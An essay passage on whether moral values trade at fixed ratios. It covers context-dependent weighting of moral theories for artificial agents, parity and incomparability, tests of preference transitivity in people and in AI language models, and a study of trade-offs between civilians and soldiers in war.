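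### Refusing to follow a ratio

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) describes a different kind of resistance in *A Series Of Unprincipled Exceptions*. Most people think a chicken's suffering matters somewhat, but less than a person's. Alexander points out that if a thousand chickens have the moral weight of one human, the suffering of chickens alone is probably within a factor of ten of all human suffering. At ten chickens per human, the chickens' total would be a hundred times larger, and at 100,000 it would be a hundred times smaller. Only a narrow range of ratios would make the two totals similar, so almost any ratio implies that one cause should far outweigh the other. Alexander thinks most reasonable premises favour the animals.

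He found the argument very convincing but declined to act on it fully, for the sake of his sanity. He compares this to giving at least 10% of one's income to charity without feeling obliged to give more. He would devote some resources to animals and keep the rest for other things, which he calls being "unprincipled in a meta-consistent" way.

Alexander accepts the ratio, at least for the sake of argument, but limits how much of his life he bases on it. He doesn't claim that chickens matter less when the conclusion is inconvenient, so this isn't evidence that the ratio itself depends on context. Anyone who inferred his ratio from his donations would get it wrong, because the donations also reflect that limit. The same problem affects any attempt to infer values from choices in which people are protecting something they haven't been asked about.

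### Changing the weights of moral theories

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) presents a formal model in which context changes weights. The model addresses how an artificial agent should act when people disagree about morality, and it assigns weights to moral theories instead of goods. Every action has a score under each theory, and each theory has a credence, the share of confidence or support it receives. The usual method multiplies an action's score under each theory by that theory's credence and adds up the results.

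In one example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can deal with only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that many patients may need if a military blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The starting credence is 0.6 in utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on well-being, and 0.4 in deontology, which judges them by rules.

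The robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil represent this with a number between 0 and 1 for each theory and each action. For the left room, utilitarianism gets 0.1 and deontology gets 1. Multiplying these by the credences of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.06 and 0.4, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives about 0.13 and 0.87. The ratio of utilitarianism's weight to deontology's falls from 3:2 to 3:20. For the right room, both numbers are 1, so the weights stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

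Because each action has its own weights, the method can reject an action that every theory favours. In a second version of the example, one theory is act utilitarianism, which requires calculating consequences every time. The other is two-level utilitarianism, which uses rules where they exist and calculation otherwise. It includes a rule for rescuing the patient but none for the insulin. The robot now has even less computing power, so every calculation gets a weight of 0.1 and the rule gets 1.

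| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarian score | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted weights of the two theories | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the left room, but the right room wins. Szabo and Modgil think this is acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

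The comparison doesn't fully justify the result. The robot's forecast about the insulin is unreliable, which might be a good reason to prefer the right room, but this doesn't affect the totals. Both theories get 0.1 for the left room, and the rescaling cancels this out, leaving the same 0.6 and 0.4 as a perfectly reliable forecast would. The right room wins only because act utilitarianism, which scores it at 0, has lost most of its weight there. Without that adjustment, the right room would score 1.2.

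The example also concerns trust more than value, since a slow processor makes an estimate of how many insulin patients will die less reliable but doesn't make those patients matter less. A case from Szabo and Modgil better illustrates changing values. A driverless car in a tunnel can avoid three pedestrians only by swerving sharply, which will probably kill its passenger. If a wider tunnel also lets the car scrape along the wall, risking injury to the passenger and one pedestrian, they suggest that the sharp swerve becomes more than morality requires. The additional option changes what the passenger can reasonably be expected to bear.

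### Whether context can explain anything

Szabo and Modgil prove that their model can turn any starting credences into any target weights, given a suitable choice of contextual numbers. For example, to turn 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.9 and 0.1, we leave the first theory's number at 1 and set the second's to 1/6. The products are 0.6 and about 0.067, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Szabo and Modgil do not present their adjustment rules as a description of how people think or as a standard for how agents should think. To work as a description, the rules would need some independent way of finding the contextual numbers, because otherwise no observation could count against them.

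The same trouble arises for single choices. The philosopher John Broome imagined Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle. But if we treat staying at home as a cowardly option in one comparison and a blameless one in the other, there are four options instead of three, and they form a ranking:

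home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home with cowardice

(Larry Temkin, another philosopher, thinks that how good an option is can itself depend on the comparison.)

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows how easily distinguishing outcomes by their context can be abused. Herb, for example, wants only a good return on his money. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of certain shares when particular others are on offer. We can remove this cycle by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes. The same method removes any cycle, so a rule against cycles would no longer forbid anything.

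Broome's answer was to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice can be such a difference, and so can the bad manners of taking the larger of two apples and leaving the smaller for one's host, an example that Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes from the economist Amartya Sen. Having Volkswagen on the list does not change what Fiat shares will earn, so Herb's preferences do form a cycle.

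Filipović doubts that this line can be drawn without circularity. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit them. To decide whether this feeling separates two outcomes, we need to know whether it changes the value of staying at home. But that seems to depend on whether Maurice may reasonably care about the feeling, which is what we were trying to find out.

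The alternatives also have problems. The philosopher James Dreier would ask Maurice to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying home without the cowardice, and would accept his ranking if he chose home. Filipović replies that Herb could pass a similar test, while Mamou describes someone with reasonable preferences who would fail it. Mamou would instead include everything relevant to the person in the description. But Filipović points out that Herb finds the competing shares very relevant, so they would be included too.

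Applying Broome's proposal therefore requires a judgement about which differences matter. That is a serious drawback for anyone who thinks rationality is only a matter of consistency, but less so in ethics, where people already argue about such differences. B and C could both accept the proposal and still disagree about whether pushing a man differs from pulling a lever in a way that justifies a preference, but they would know that this was what they disagreed about.

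Before anyone looks at the answers, a testable context model should specify which circumstances change a weight. The person who counts a life as worth 4 cases of blindness or 100 broken legs might give half weight to drivers who caused their own crash. Saving such a driver's life should then be worth as much as healing 50 broken legs in other people, and curing such a driver's blindness should be worth 12.5. Between two such drivers, a life should still be worth 4 cases of blindness. If the person answers 7 instead of 4, or if the discount disappears when the survey describes deaths instead of survivors, the model is wrong or incomplete. The model also can't explain a changed answer by the date alone. C says she would push the man tomorrow if she cared less about him then, but the passing of a day is no reason to value his life less.

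The number of contexts also affects whether a context-dependent model can be tested. With sixteen values and five contexts, a model would need at most 75 weights to account for 600 answers, so many answers could still contradict it. But if every question counts as its own context, each answer gets its own ratio and no answer could contradict the model.

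## The case that some moral values have no exact ratio

Suppose a charity can either save one person's life or cure ten people of blindness. Someone who knows all the facts may think neither option is better. If they mean the two are equal, they value one life at exactly ten cures, a ratio of 10:1. But they may mean that they don't rank the two at all. Their judgements would then be incomplete, even though they contain no cycle and don't depend on context.

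### The small-improvement argument

Improving one option slightly is a way to test whether the two are equal. Suppose the charity can now cure an eleventh person. Curing eleven people is clearly better than curing ten. If curing ten were exactly as good as saving the life, curing eleven would have to be better than saving the life. Yet someone who was torn before may well still be torn. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument:

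1. Saving the life is neither better nor worse than curing ten people.
2. Curing eleven people is better than curing ten.
3. Curing eleven people is not better than saving the life.
4. Whatever is better than one of two equally good options is better than the other, so saving the life and curing ten people are not equally good.

Ronald de Sousa gave an early version of this argument in 1974. He described a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, but she doesn't prefer $1,500 to her virtue. The best-known version comes from Joseph Raz, who compared successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, suggests that moral requirements, such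 as a duty to keep promises and a duty not to cause unnecessary pain, can be just as hard to compare.

### Incomparability and parity

Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them. Chang thinks many such pairs are instead on a par, which she considers a fourth way for two things to compare, alongside better, worse and equally good.

Chang's argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, assuming that neither is more creative and that they aren't equally creative. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable. A long series of sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the last in a single respect. Chang thinks so small a difference can't make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart if the previous one was comparable with him. It follows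 that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and since neither is more creative, less creative or equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them.

This argument looks like the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so even a single grain would count as one. Chang replies that "comparable", unlike "heap", doesn't seem to come in degrees, but she isn't sure that this settles the matter. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "comparable" is vague and that her defence fails.

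Chang also accepts that a small change can make two incomparable outcomes comparable when a strict rule governs the comparison. Suppose one outcome is better than another only if it leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. Two people's levels of well-being are 10 and 9 in one outcome, and 9 and 10 in the other. The rule ranks neither outcome higher. Raising the first person's level in the second outcome from 9 to 10 makes that outcome better. Someone who treats certain rights as strict rules might find real incomparability where those rights apply.

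Saving lives and curing blindness can be compared at the extremes, even if some amounts in between have no exact ranking. Almost anyone would save one life before curing one person of blindness, and many would cure a million people of blindness before saving one life.

### Rankings that a person may adopt

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Values Compared*, offers a precise model of this. It develops the philosopher Joshua Gert's idea that calling one thing better means that people ought to prefer it. Sometimes more than one preference is permissible, so Rabinowicz considers all the rankings that a person may rationally hold:

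- One option is better than another if every permissible ranking places it higher.
- Two options are equally good if every permissible ranking places them level.
- Two options are on a par if one permissible ranking places the first higher and another places the second higher.
- Two options are incomparable if every permissible ranking leaves a gap between them, so that a person may neither prefer one nor be indifferent.

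Rabinowicz thinks the most promising examples of incomparability are tragic dilemmas such as Sophie's Choice, in which a mother must choose which of her children to save. Even in these cases, he suspects the objection to having a preference may be moral rather than rational.

We can apply the model to value ratios by letting each permissible ranking use its own weights. Suppose a person may count saving one life as worth curing anywhere from 5 to 20 cases of blindness. The table shows the net result, measured in cures, if the charity gives up saving one life in return for various numbers of cures.

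| Cures gained | Net result at 5:1 | Net result at 20:1 | Verdict on the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +25 | +10 | Better |
| 11 | +6 | −9 | Undetermined |
| 10 | +5 | −10 | Undetermined |
| 3 | −2 | −17 | Worse |

Eleven cures are better than ten on every permissible weight, but whether either is better than the life depends on which weight is used. These are the judgements in the small-improvement argument. In Rabinowicz's terms, ten cures and the life are on a par, because it is permissible to prefer either.

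The range has to apply to the ratio between the goods, not to each option separately. Gert gave each option its own range of values and counted it as better only if its lowest value was above the other's highest. Suppose a cure counts as 1 and a life as anything from 5 to 20. Saving a life and also curing someone then ranges from 6 to 21. Since 6 is less than 20, Gert's rule doesn't rank this above saving the life alone, which is absurd. Rabinowicz's model avoids the problem because each ranking gives the life the same weight in both options. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005) also rejects separate ranges as a way to represent parity.

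For the same reason, multiplying the ends of two ranges can be misleading. Suppose a person may use either of two sets of weights:

| | Life in cases of blindness | Case of blindness in broken legs | Life in broken legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| Second set | 20 | 15 | 300 |

The ratios multiply exactly within each set. But multiplying the lowest figures gives 75 broken legs for a life and multiplying the highest gives 800, although the only permissible values are 200 and 300. If an interviewer insists on exact answers, the person might say 5 to the first question, 15 to the second and 300 to the third. Each answer is permissible, but together they violate multiplicative consistency, because 5 times 15 is 75, not 300.

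### Raleigh's objection

The last step of the small-improvement argument assumes that whatever is better than one of two equal options is better than the other, which is a form of transitivity. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone could instead assume completeness and use the same case to reject transitivity. If neither the life nor the ten cures is better, completeness implies that they are equal. Eleven cures are better than ten but not better than the life, so transitivity fails.

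Both arguments share their first three steps, which conflict with transitivity and completeness together but don't show which one to give up. Raleigh argues that money pumps don't settle the question, because the money pumps that support transitivity assume completeness. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, because it is more central than completeness to our ordinary idea of rational choice.

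Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, prove that the three judgements are compatible with a complete ranking without cycles. In one such ranking, the life is equal to ten cures and also to eleven, even though eleven cures are better than ten. Something similar happens in perception, where a person may be unable to taste the difference one grain of sugar makes but can taste the difference a hundred make. But the charity's donor can easily tell ten cures from eleven, so a failure to notice the improvement can't explain this ranking.

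Raleigh's objection weakens the case for incompleteness, but it doesn't show that exact ratios exist. If a life is equal to ten cures and also to eleven, its value ratio is both 10:1 and 11:1, so no single number can represent it. An exact ratio requires both completeness and transitivity, so anyone who believes in one has to reject at least one of the three judgements. The legal philosopher Donald Regan does this. He thinks a fully rational person in a hard case would conclude only that they are uncertain how the options compare.

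### Two permissible trades that end in a loss

A person with a range of permissible ratios can still make trades that lead to a worse outcome. Suppose a donor has a grant that will cure eleven people of blindness. A broker offers to use it to save a life instead, and the donor agrees. The broker then offers to use it to cure ten people of blindness, and the donor agrees again. Each trade was permissible, but the grant will now cure ten people instead of eleven.

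Unlike the victim of a standard money pump, the donor could have refused either trade without choosing something they considered worse. *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a rule against choosing an option you consider worse than one you previously turned down, which prevents the loss. Under this rule, a donor who has turned down eleven cures may keep the grant for saving the life or accept twelve cures, but may not accept ten.

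This rule is easier to defend than refusing every offer in a money pump that exploits cyclic preferences. The donor doesn't think ten cures are better than the life, so refusing them doesn't go against any preference. But the rule makes choices depend on history, since another donor with the same values who had never been offered eleven cures could accept the ten.

The proof that the rule never conflicts with a person's preferences assumes that their strict preferences are transitive, that they know what offers are coming and that they can reason backwards from later choices. If the chance to save the life unexpectedly disappeared, for example, leaving a choice between ten cures and nine, the rule would forbid both.

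Hospital departments that trade lives against cures at different rates can cause the same kind of loss, even if every rate is within the permissible range. If one department gives up a life for six cures and another gives up nineteen cures for a life, the hospital saves the same number of lives but cures thirteen fewer people. This is a good reason for an institution to adopt a fixed ratio, such as 12:1, even if several other ratios are just as acceptable.

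### A real range or an unsure respondent

A small improvement can distinguish a range from exact equality, but not from uncertainty about an exact ratio. Someone who thinks there is an exact ratio, but knows only that it lies between 5:1 and 20:1, will also hesitate over ten cures and will still hesitate over eleven.

Chang argues that ignorance doesn't explain every hard case. Someone tasting coffee and tea may find that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. They don't seem to be missing any fact about their own taste. She also describes a committee that studies two philosophers' work in detail and concludes that neither shows more talent. Chang thinks the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion and hasn't merely failed to find a difference.

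The drinks example is convincing, but few people think they have the same authority over whether a life matters more than ten people's sight as they have over which drink they prefer. The example is more relevant to how someone in fact judges, since people know a good deal about their own moral urges. The committee is a weaker example, because we would also expect long study to produce no clear winner if the difference were too small for its members to detect.

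In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) ran the first experiments on such choices. In hard cases, a significant majority of participants gave answers that the researchers classed as violating transitivity. But they tested for the small-improvement pattern, which incomplete judgements would also produce.

They also tested for incomparability by measuring how large an improvement people needed before choosing the improved option. They reasoned that if careers in law and art are incomparable, people who choose law with extra holidays must be choosing it for the holidays, so those who care more about holidays should need fewer of them. They found evidence that people don't treat the options in some hard cases as incomparable, and thought parity or rough equality was a better interpretation. But a range of permissible weights also implies that people who value each holiday more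 will need fewer, so the test doesn't clearly separate that view from incomparability.

In a follow-up, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) found that most people showed the intransitive pattern only when the choice was important. This may reflect caution, since people may be less willing to commit themselves when more is at stake. Most also thought it appropriate to settle a hard choice by a random procedure, which is reasonable if the options are on a par, but also if the person choosing has no idea which is better.

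A better test would be to ask people for the lowest and highest ratios they find acceptable and, separately, whether they are unsure. The researchers could then tell them more about what living with blindness is like, give them time to think, and ask again. If a range of 5:1 to 20:1 narrowed to between 9:1 and 11:1, most of the original width was probably uncertainty. If the range stayed the same and people felt confident about both ends, it would be more likely to be real, though some uncertainty about value might never go away.

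The researchers could also ask people how they would respond if an adviser whose moral judgement they trusted recommended 12:1. Someone unsure of the right ratio has a reason to move towards 12:1 and stop regarding 6:1 as acceptable. Someone with a real range could accept 12:1 as reasonable and still think 6:1 is reasonable too.

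## Do people's moral choices form a transitive ranking?

Someone who accepts a range of ratios, or who is unsure, may answer the same forced choice differently when asked twice. This makes cycles hard to detect in real people. The donors in the earlier examples had cyclic preferences by assumption, but a researcher sees only people's answers, some of which are mistakes.

Someone with a transitive ranking can still produce cycles by mistake. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, but picks the wrong option 10% of the time in each comparison. They will produce a cycle if they slip only when comparing A with C (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), or if they slip in both of the other comparisons but not in that one (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9). The total chance is 9%, compared with 25% for someone who answers by tossing a coin. Seven options contain 35 sets of three, so a person with a transitive ranking and a 10%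 error rate will produce about three cycles on average. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Intransitivity Is Invisible* that error is the best explanation of any apparent cycle among moral intuitions.

### Tversky's gambles

Asking people the same questions many times helps to distinguish a cycle in their preferences from a mistake. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky did this with gambles, and his study became the best-known evidence for intransitive preferences. Each of his five gambles offered a slightly larger prize than the one before, at slightly worse odds. He expected some people to ignore a small difference in the odds and take the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when the difference was large. Such a person would prefer each gamble to the one before it, but would also prefer the first gamble to the last.

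Tversky selected eight students from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles. Each student made 20 choices between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs. He counted a student as preferring the gamble they chose more than half the time, and some students' majority choices formed cycles.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never has cyclic preferences. They imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week, at whichever of two places is nearer to where she is teaching that day. From Monday's classroom, the alumni centre is nearest, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over many weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library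 over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle even though she has a clear ranking every day.

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne also reanalysed Tversky's results with a more suitable test and found only one statistically significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested whether each student's choices could have come from a changing mix of rankings, like the academic's. Six of the eight students had choice proportions that no such mix would produce exactly, but only one student's proportions differed from the model by more than chance could explain.

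They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using updated prizes and two new sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices. One student failed the test on two of the three sets, and the other 17 passed on all three. The test was reasonably powerful. In simulations based on 1,000 patterns that no mix of rankings could produce, it rejected 76.6%. *Risky decision making* lists other failed attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern.

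Counting cycles would have given a different impression, because six sets of answers that fitted a mix of rankings perfectly contained more cycles than one of the two sets that failed. A count can also exaggerate a single odd judgement. If someone prefers larger numbers to smaller ones from 0 to 101, but prefers 0 to 2, they have one cycle. If the exception is instead that they prefer 0 to 101, they have 100 cycles.

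### Three models of transitive choice

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out three models of how someone with transitive preferences might answer. All three concern choice probabilities, meaning how often the person would choose one option over another if they faced the same pair many times.

- In the weak utility model, the person has one ranking and chooses the higher-ranked option in every pair at least half of the time.
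- In the high certainty model, the person has one ranking and follows it at least 90% of the time in every pair.
- In the general random utility model, the person may have many rankings. They draw one each time they choose and follow it without error, so the probability that they choose A over B is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B.

A person with fixed ratios has one ranking of any set of options, so their answers should fit the weak utility model as long as they choose the option they rank higher more often than not. If they rarely make mistakes, their answers should also fit the high certainty model. The general random utility model requires a ranking at each moment but lets it change between answers. It could describe someone with several permissible rankings, as in Rabinowicz's account, who settles on one whenever a survey forces a choice.

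Choices can fit a mix of rankings without fitting any single one. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 60% of the time. The majority choices form a cycle, which rules out the weak utility model. But the person could be using the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often for 80% of their answers, and the three reverse rankings equally often for the other 20%. Each of the first three rankings agrees with two of the three majority choices, and each of the reverse rankings agrees with one. Each majority choice therefore has probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

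Choices can also fit the weak utility model without fitting any mix of rankings. Suppose someone chooses A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time. The ranking ABC matches the majority choice in every pair, so the weak utility model fits. A mix of rankings that matched the first two percentages would put A below B 5% of the time and B below C 5% of the time, so it could put A below C at most 10% of the time. But this person chooses C over A 45% of the time.

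In any ranking of three options, one or two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A" are true. In a mix of rankings, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. They add up to 1.8 in the 60% example and 2.35 in the 95% example.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak utility | High certainty | General random utility |
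|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes | No | Yes |

### Twenty-eight people and seven moral principles

Regenwetter, Currie, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied models of this kind to moral choices in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*. They describe their study as the first mathematically correct test of whether moral preferences are transitive. The 28 participants repeatedly chose between violations of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. These principles came from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds.

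Every participant's choices were consistent with both the weak utility model and the general random utility model, but a version of the weak utility model that allowed little noise performed poorly. The general random utility model did best in a direct comparison. The researchers concluded that moral preferences are transitive but uncertain, and that they vary enormously between people. Even so, Wasson and colleagues report that most participants ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad.

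These results support the claim that moral judgements form rankings, but give less support to fixed ratios. In the best-performing model, a person's ranking can change from one answer to the next. If someone judges a betrayal worse than an insult on one occasion and the insult worse on another, the ratio of the betrayal's badness to the insult's has gone from above 1 to below 1.

The tests are very demanding in one respect, because few of the possible sets of choices form a ranking. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and there are 2,097,152 ways to pick a winner in every pair, but only 5,040 of these (0.24%) form a ranking. If people had firm preferences that followed no order, about one person in 416 would have a ranking by chance, so it would be extremely unlikely for all 28 to have one.

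The tests are much easier for people without firm preferences to pass. As the last row of the table shows, someone who tosses a coin for every answer fits both of the models that all 28 participants fitted. Chance also makes weak cycles hard to detect. Suppose someone follows a cycle 60% of the time, and a researcher asks about each pair 20 times. The person will typically make the cyclic choice 12 times for each pair, but 20 coin tosses produce at least 12 heads about a quarter of the time. Most participants agreed about physical care and loyalty, so they were not all answering at random. But we should have less confidence in the order of principles that a participant found hard to separate.

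### Cycles that choice proportions can hide

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agrees that there is very little evidence for the cycles Tversky reported. But Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, argues that tests based on choice proportions can't show that preferences are transitive. Imagine two people who each compare A with B, B with C and A with C in 100 separate rounds:

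| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | ABC in 33 rounds, CAB in 33 and BCA in 34 | A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 rounds, and the reverse cycle in 34 |
| A over B | 66% | 66% |
| B over C | 67% | 66% |
| C over A | 67% | 66% |

The first person gives a transitive ranking in every round and the second gives a cycle in every round, but their choice proportions are almost identical, and both sets of proportions fit the general random utility model. A researcher can tell the two people apart only by checking which answers each gave in the same round.

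Birnbaum also objects that the statistical test in *Transitivity of Preferences* treats each answer as an independent draw from a mix of preferences that stays the same throughout the study. If a person's preferences drift, answers they give close together should agree more than answers they give far apart. Birnbaum found this pattern in 15 of the 18 students. If each student had a 50% chance of showing it by luck, the probability that 15 or more would do so is 0.004.

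Birnbaum instead asks every question twice in the same session. If we assume that a person's true preferences stay the same within a session, any reversal must be an error. Someone who errs with probability e reverses their answer with probability 2e(1 − e), because a reversal requires an error on one occasion and not on the other. If they reverse 18% of their answers, e is 10%. Once researchers know the error rate for each question, they can estimate how often the person's true preferences formed each ranking or cycle.

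Someone with a transitive ranking can also fail the random utility test if their error rates differ between questions. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of a person who always ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but errs 10% of the time on those two comparisons and 30% of the time when comparing X with Z. They choose X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time and Z over X 30% of the time. These rates add up to 2.1, but no mix of transitive rankings can produce a total above 2.

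Birnbaum's 2021 study gave 22 people each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. It used gambles that other researchers had designed to produce cycles. One set was:

- X, two equal chances of £15 and one of £3
- Y, £10 for certain
- Z, one chance of £27 and two equal chances of £5

If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two-thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two-thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five-ninths of the time. Anyone who always chooses the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, which is a cycle. Seven of the 22 people in the study showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least some of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences had changed during the study.

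This shows that some people can have real cycles, at least for gambles designed to produce them. Cycles seem much rarer with gambles like Tversky's. In an earlier study of 327 people, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that only 1% had truly intransitive preferences among three such gambles.

Birnbaum's criticism also applies to the 28-person study, because both models that fitted every participant's data concern choice proportions. Some participants could have fitted both models while holding cyclic moral preferences part of the time. Ruling out this possibility would require analysing which answers each person gave together.

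### Trading civilians against soldiers

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) varied the amounts at stake, so their war study is more informative about ratios. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, the country could sacrifice no civilians and lose 6 million soldiers, sacrifice 3 million civilians and lose no soldiers, or choose something in between.

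Each participant judged 21 scenarios, with between 1.17 and 7 soldiers saved for each civilian sacrificed. 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once. This counts against a theory from the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene that people experience the rule against harming bystanders as an absolute demand, which they can't weigh against the number of lives saved. Of the people who made any compromise in a given version of the dilemma, 85% made at least three, so occasional slips don't explain the compromises.

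To test for consistency, Guzmán and colleagues used the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. The idea is that choosing one outcome from a set shows that the person considers it at least as good as the others. Take two of the scenarios, with lives in millions:

| Scenario | Available outcomes (civilians spared, soldiers saved) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 soldiers saved per civilian | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (2, 0) |
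| 2 soldiers saved per civilian | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (0, 6) |

In the first scenario, this person considers sparing 2 million civilians at least as good as saving 7 million soldiers, and therefore better than saving 6 million. In the second, they consider saving 6 million soldiers at least as good as sparing 2 million civilians and saving 2 million soldiers, and therefore better than sparing the 2 million civilians alone. These judgements contradict each other. GARP also rules out contradictions that appear only across a chain of scenarios, so it tests transitivity as well as direct consistency.

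In the main version of the dilemma, in which neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war, 71% of participants never violated GARP. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 violations out of a possible 152. A better comparison is with simulated people who responded to the numbers as the participants did on average but had no consistent preferences. Their median was 45, and almost none had zero violations.

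The 71% includes people who gave the same extreme answer in all 21 scenarios and so could not have contradicted themselves. Among people who made compromises, 59% had no violations. For comparison, Guzmán and colleagues took participants with perfectly consistent answers and changed one answer at random, which left only 39% without a violation.

Consistent choices don't prove that a person weighed the values at stake. Someone who always chose the outcome halfway between the two extremes would satisfy GARP, apart from rounding, even if they never weighed civilians against soldiers. Guzmán and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises. Most people probably didn't follow the halfway rule, though, because the average share of soldiers they saved rose with the number of soldiers saved per civilian.

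### Consistent choices without a constant ratio

If a person's choices satisfy GARP, a single utility function can account for them, but that function need not have a constant ratio between civilians and soldiers. A constant ratio leads to all-or-nothing choices, as with the dissident's week of speech and recovery. Someone who always counted one civilian as worth three soldiers would have no reason to compromise unless sacrificing one civilian saved exactly three soldiers. In the main version, 64% of participants made at least one compromise, so a constant ratio describes most of them poorly. The other participants' answers could reflect constant ratios, including ratios so high or low that they always chose the same extreme.

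Guzmán and colleagues also fitted a utility function to the average answers. If c is the number of civilians who survive and s the number of soldiers, the function is approximately:

√(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

This is a weighted form of the earlier example √x + √y, in which the ranking was perfect but the ratio changed with the amounts. The weight α was 0.61 in the main version. At that weight, one more civilian is worth about 1.25 more soldiers when equal numbers of each survive, and about 2.5 when four times as many soldiers as civilians survive.

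Each participant also judged the same 21 scenarios in a second version, in which either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

| Version | Made at least one compromise | No GARP violations | Soldiers worth one civilian, if equal numbers survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 57% | 77% | 1.0 |
| Neither group was willing | 64% | 71% | 1.25 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 47% | 78% | 2.1 |

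The ratio roughly doubles between the first version and the last, but people were about equally consistent within each, as the context model predicts.

But the study covers only tradeoffs between civilians' and soldiers' lives, which are much easier to compare than lives and beauty, or freedom and knowledge. Because it involves only two goods, it also couldn't reveal a cycle among three, such as saving a life, curing blindness and curing migraines.

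### When pooling answers creates a ranking

Wasson and colleagues found that combining answers can make judgements look more orderly than they are. They asked five AI language models which of two moral violations was worse, using the same seven principles as the 28-person study. Each model judged six groups of examples, with every pair in both orders, which made 60 sets of choices. They turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and read the choice probabilities directly from each model.

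A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, and a mix of rankings (the random utility test) fitted only 13. But when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both tests. The average for Google's Gemini passed the random utility test, although all 12 of its individual sets had failed it.

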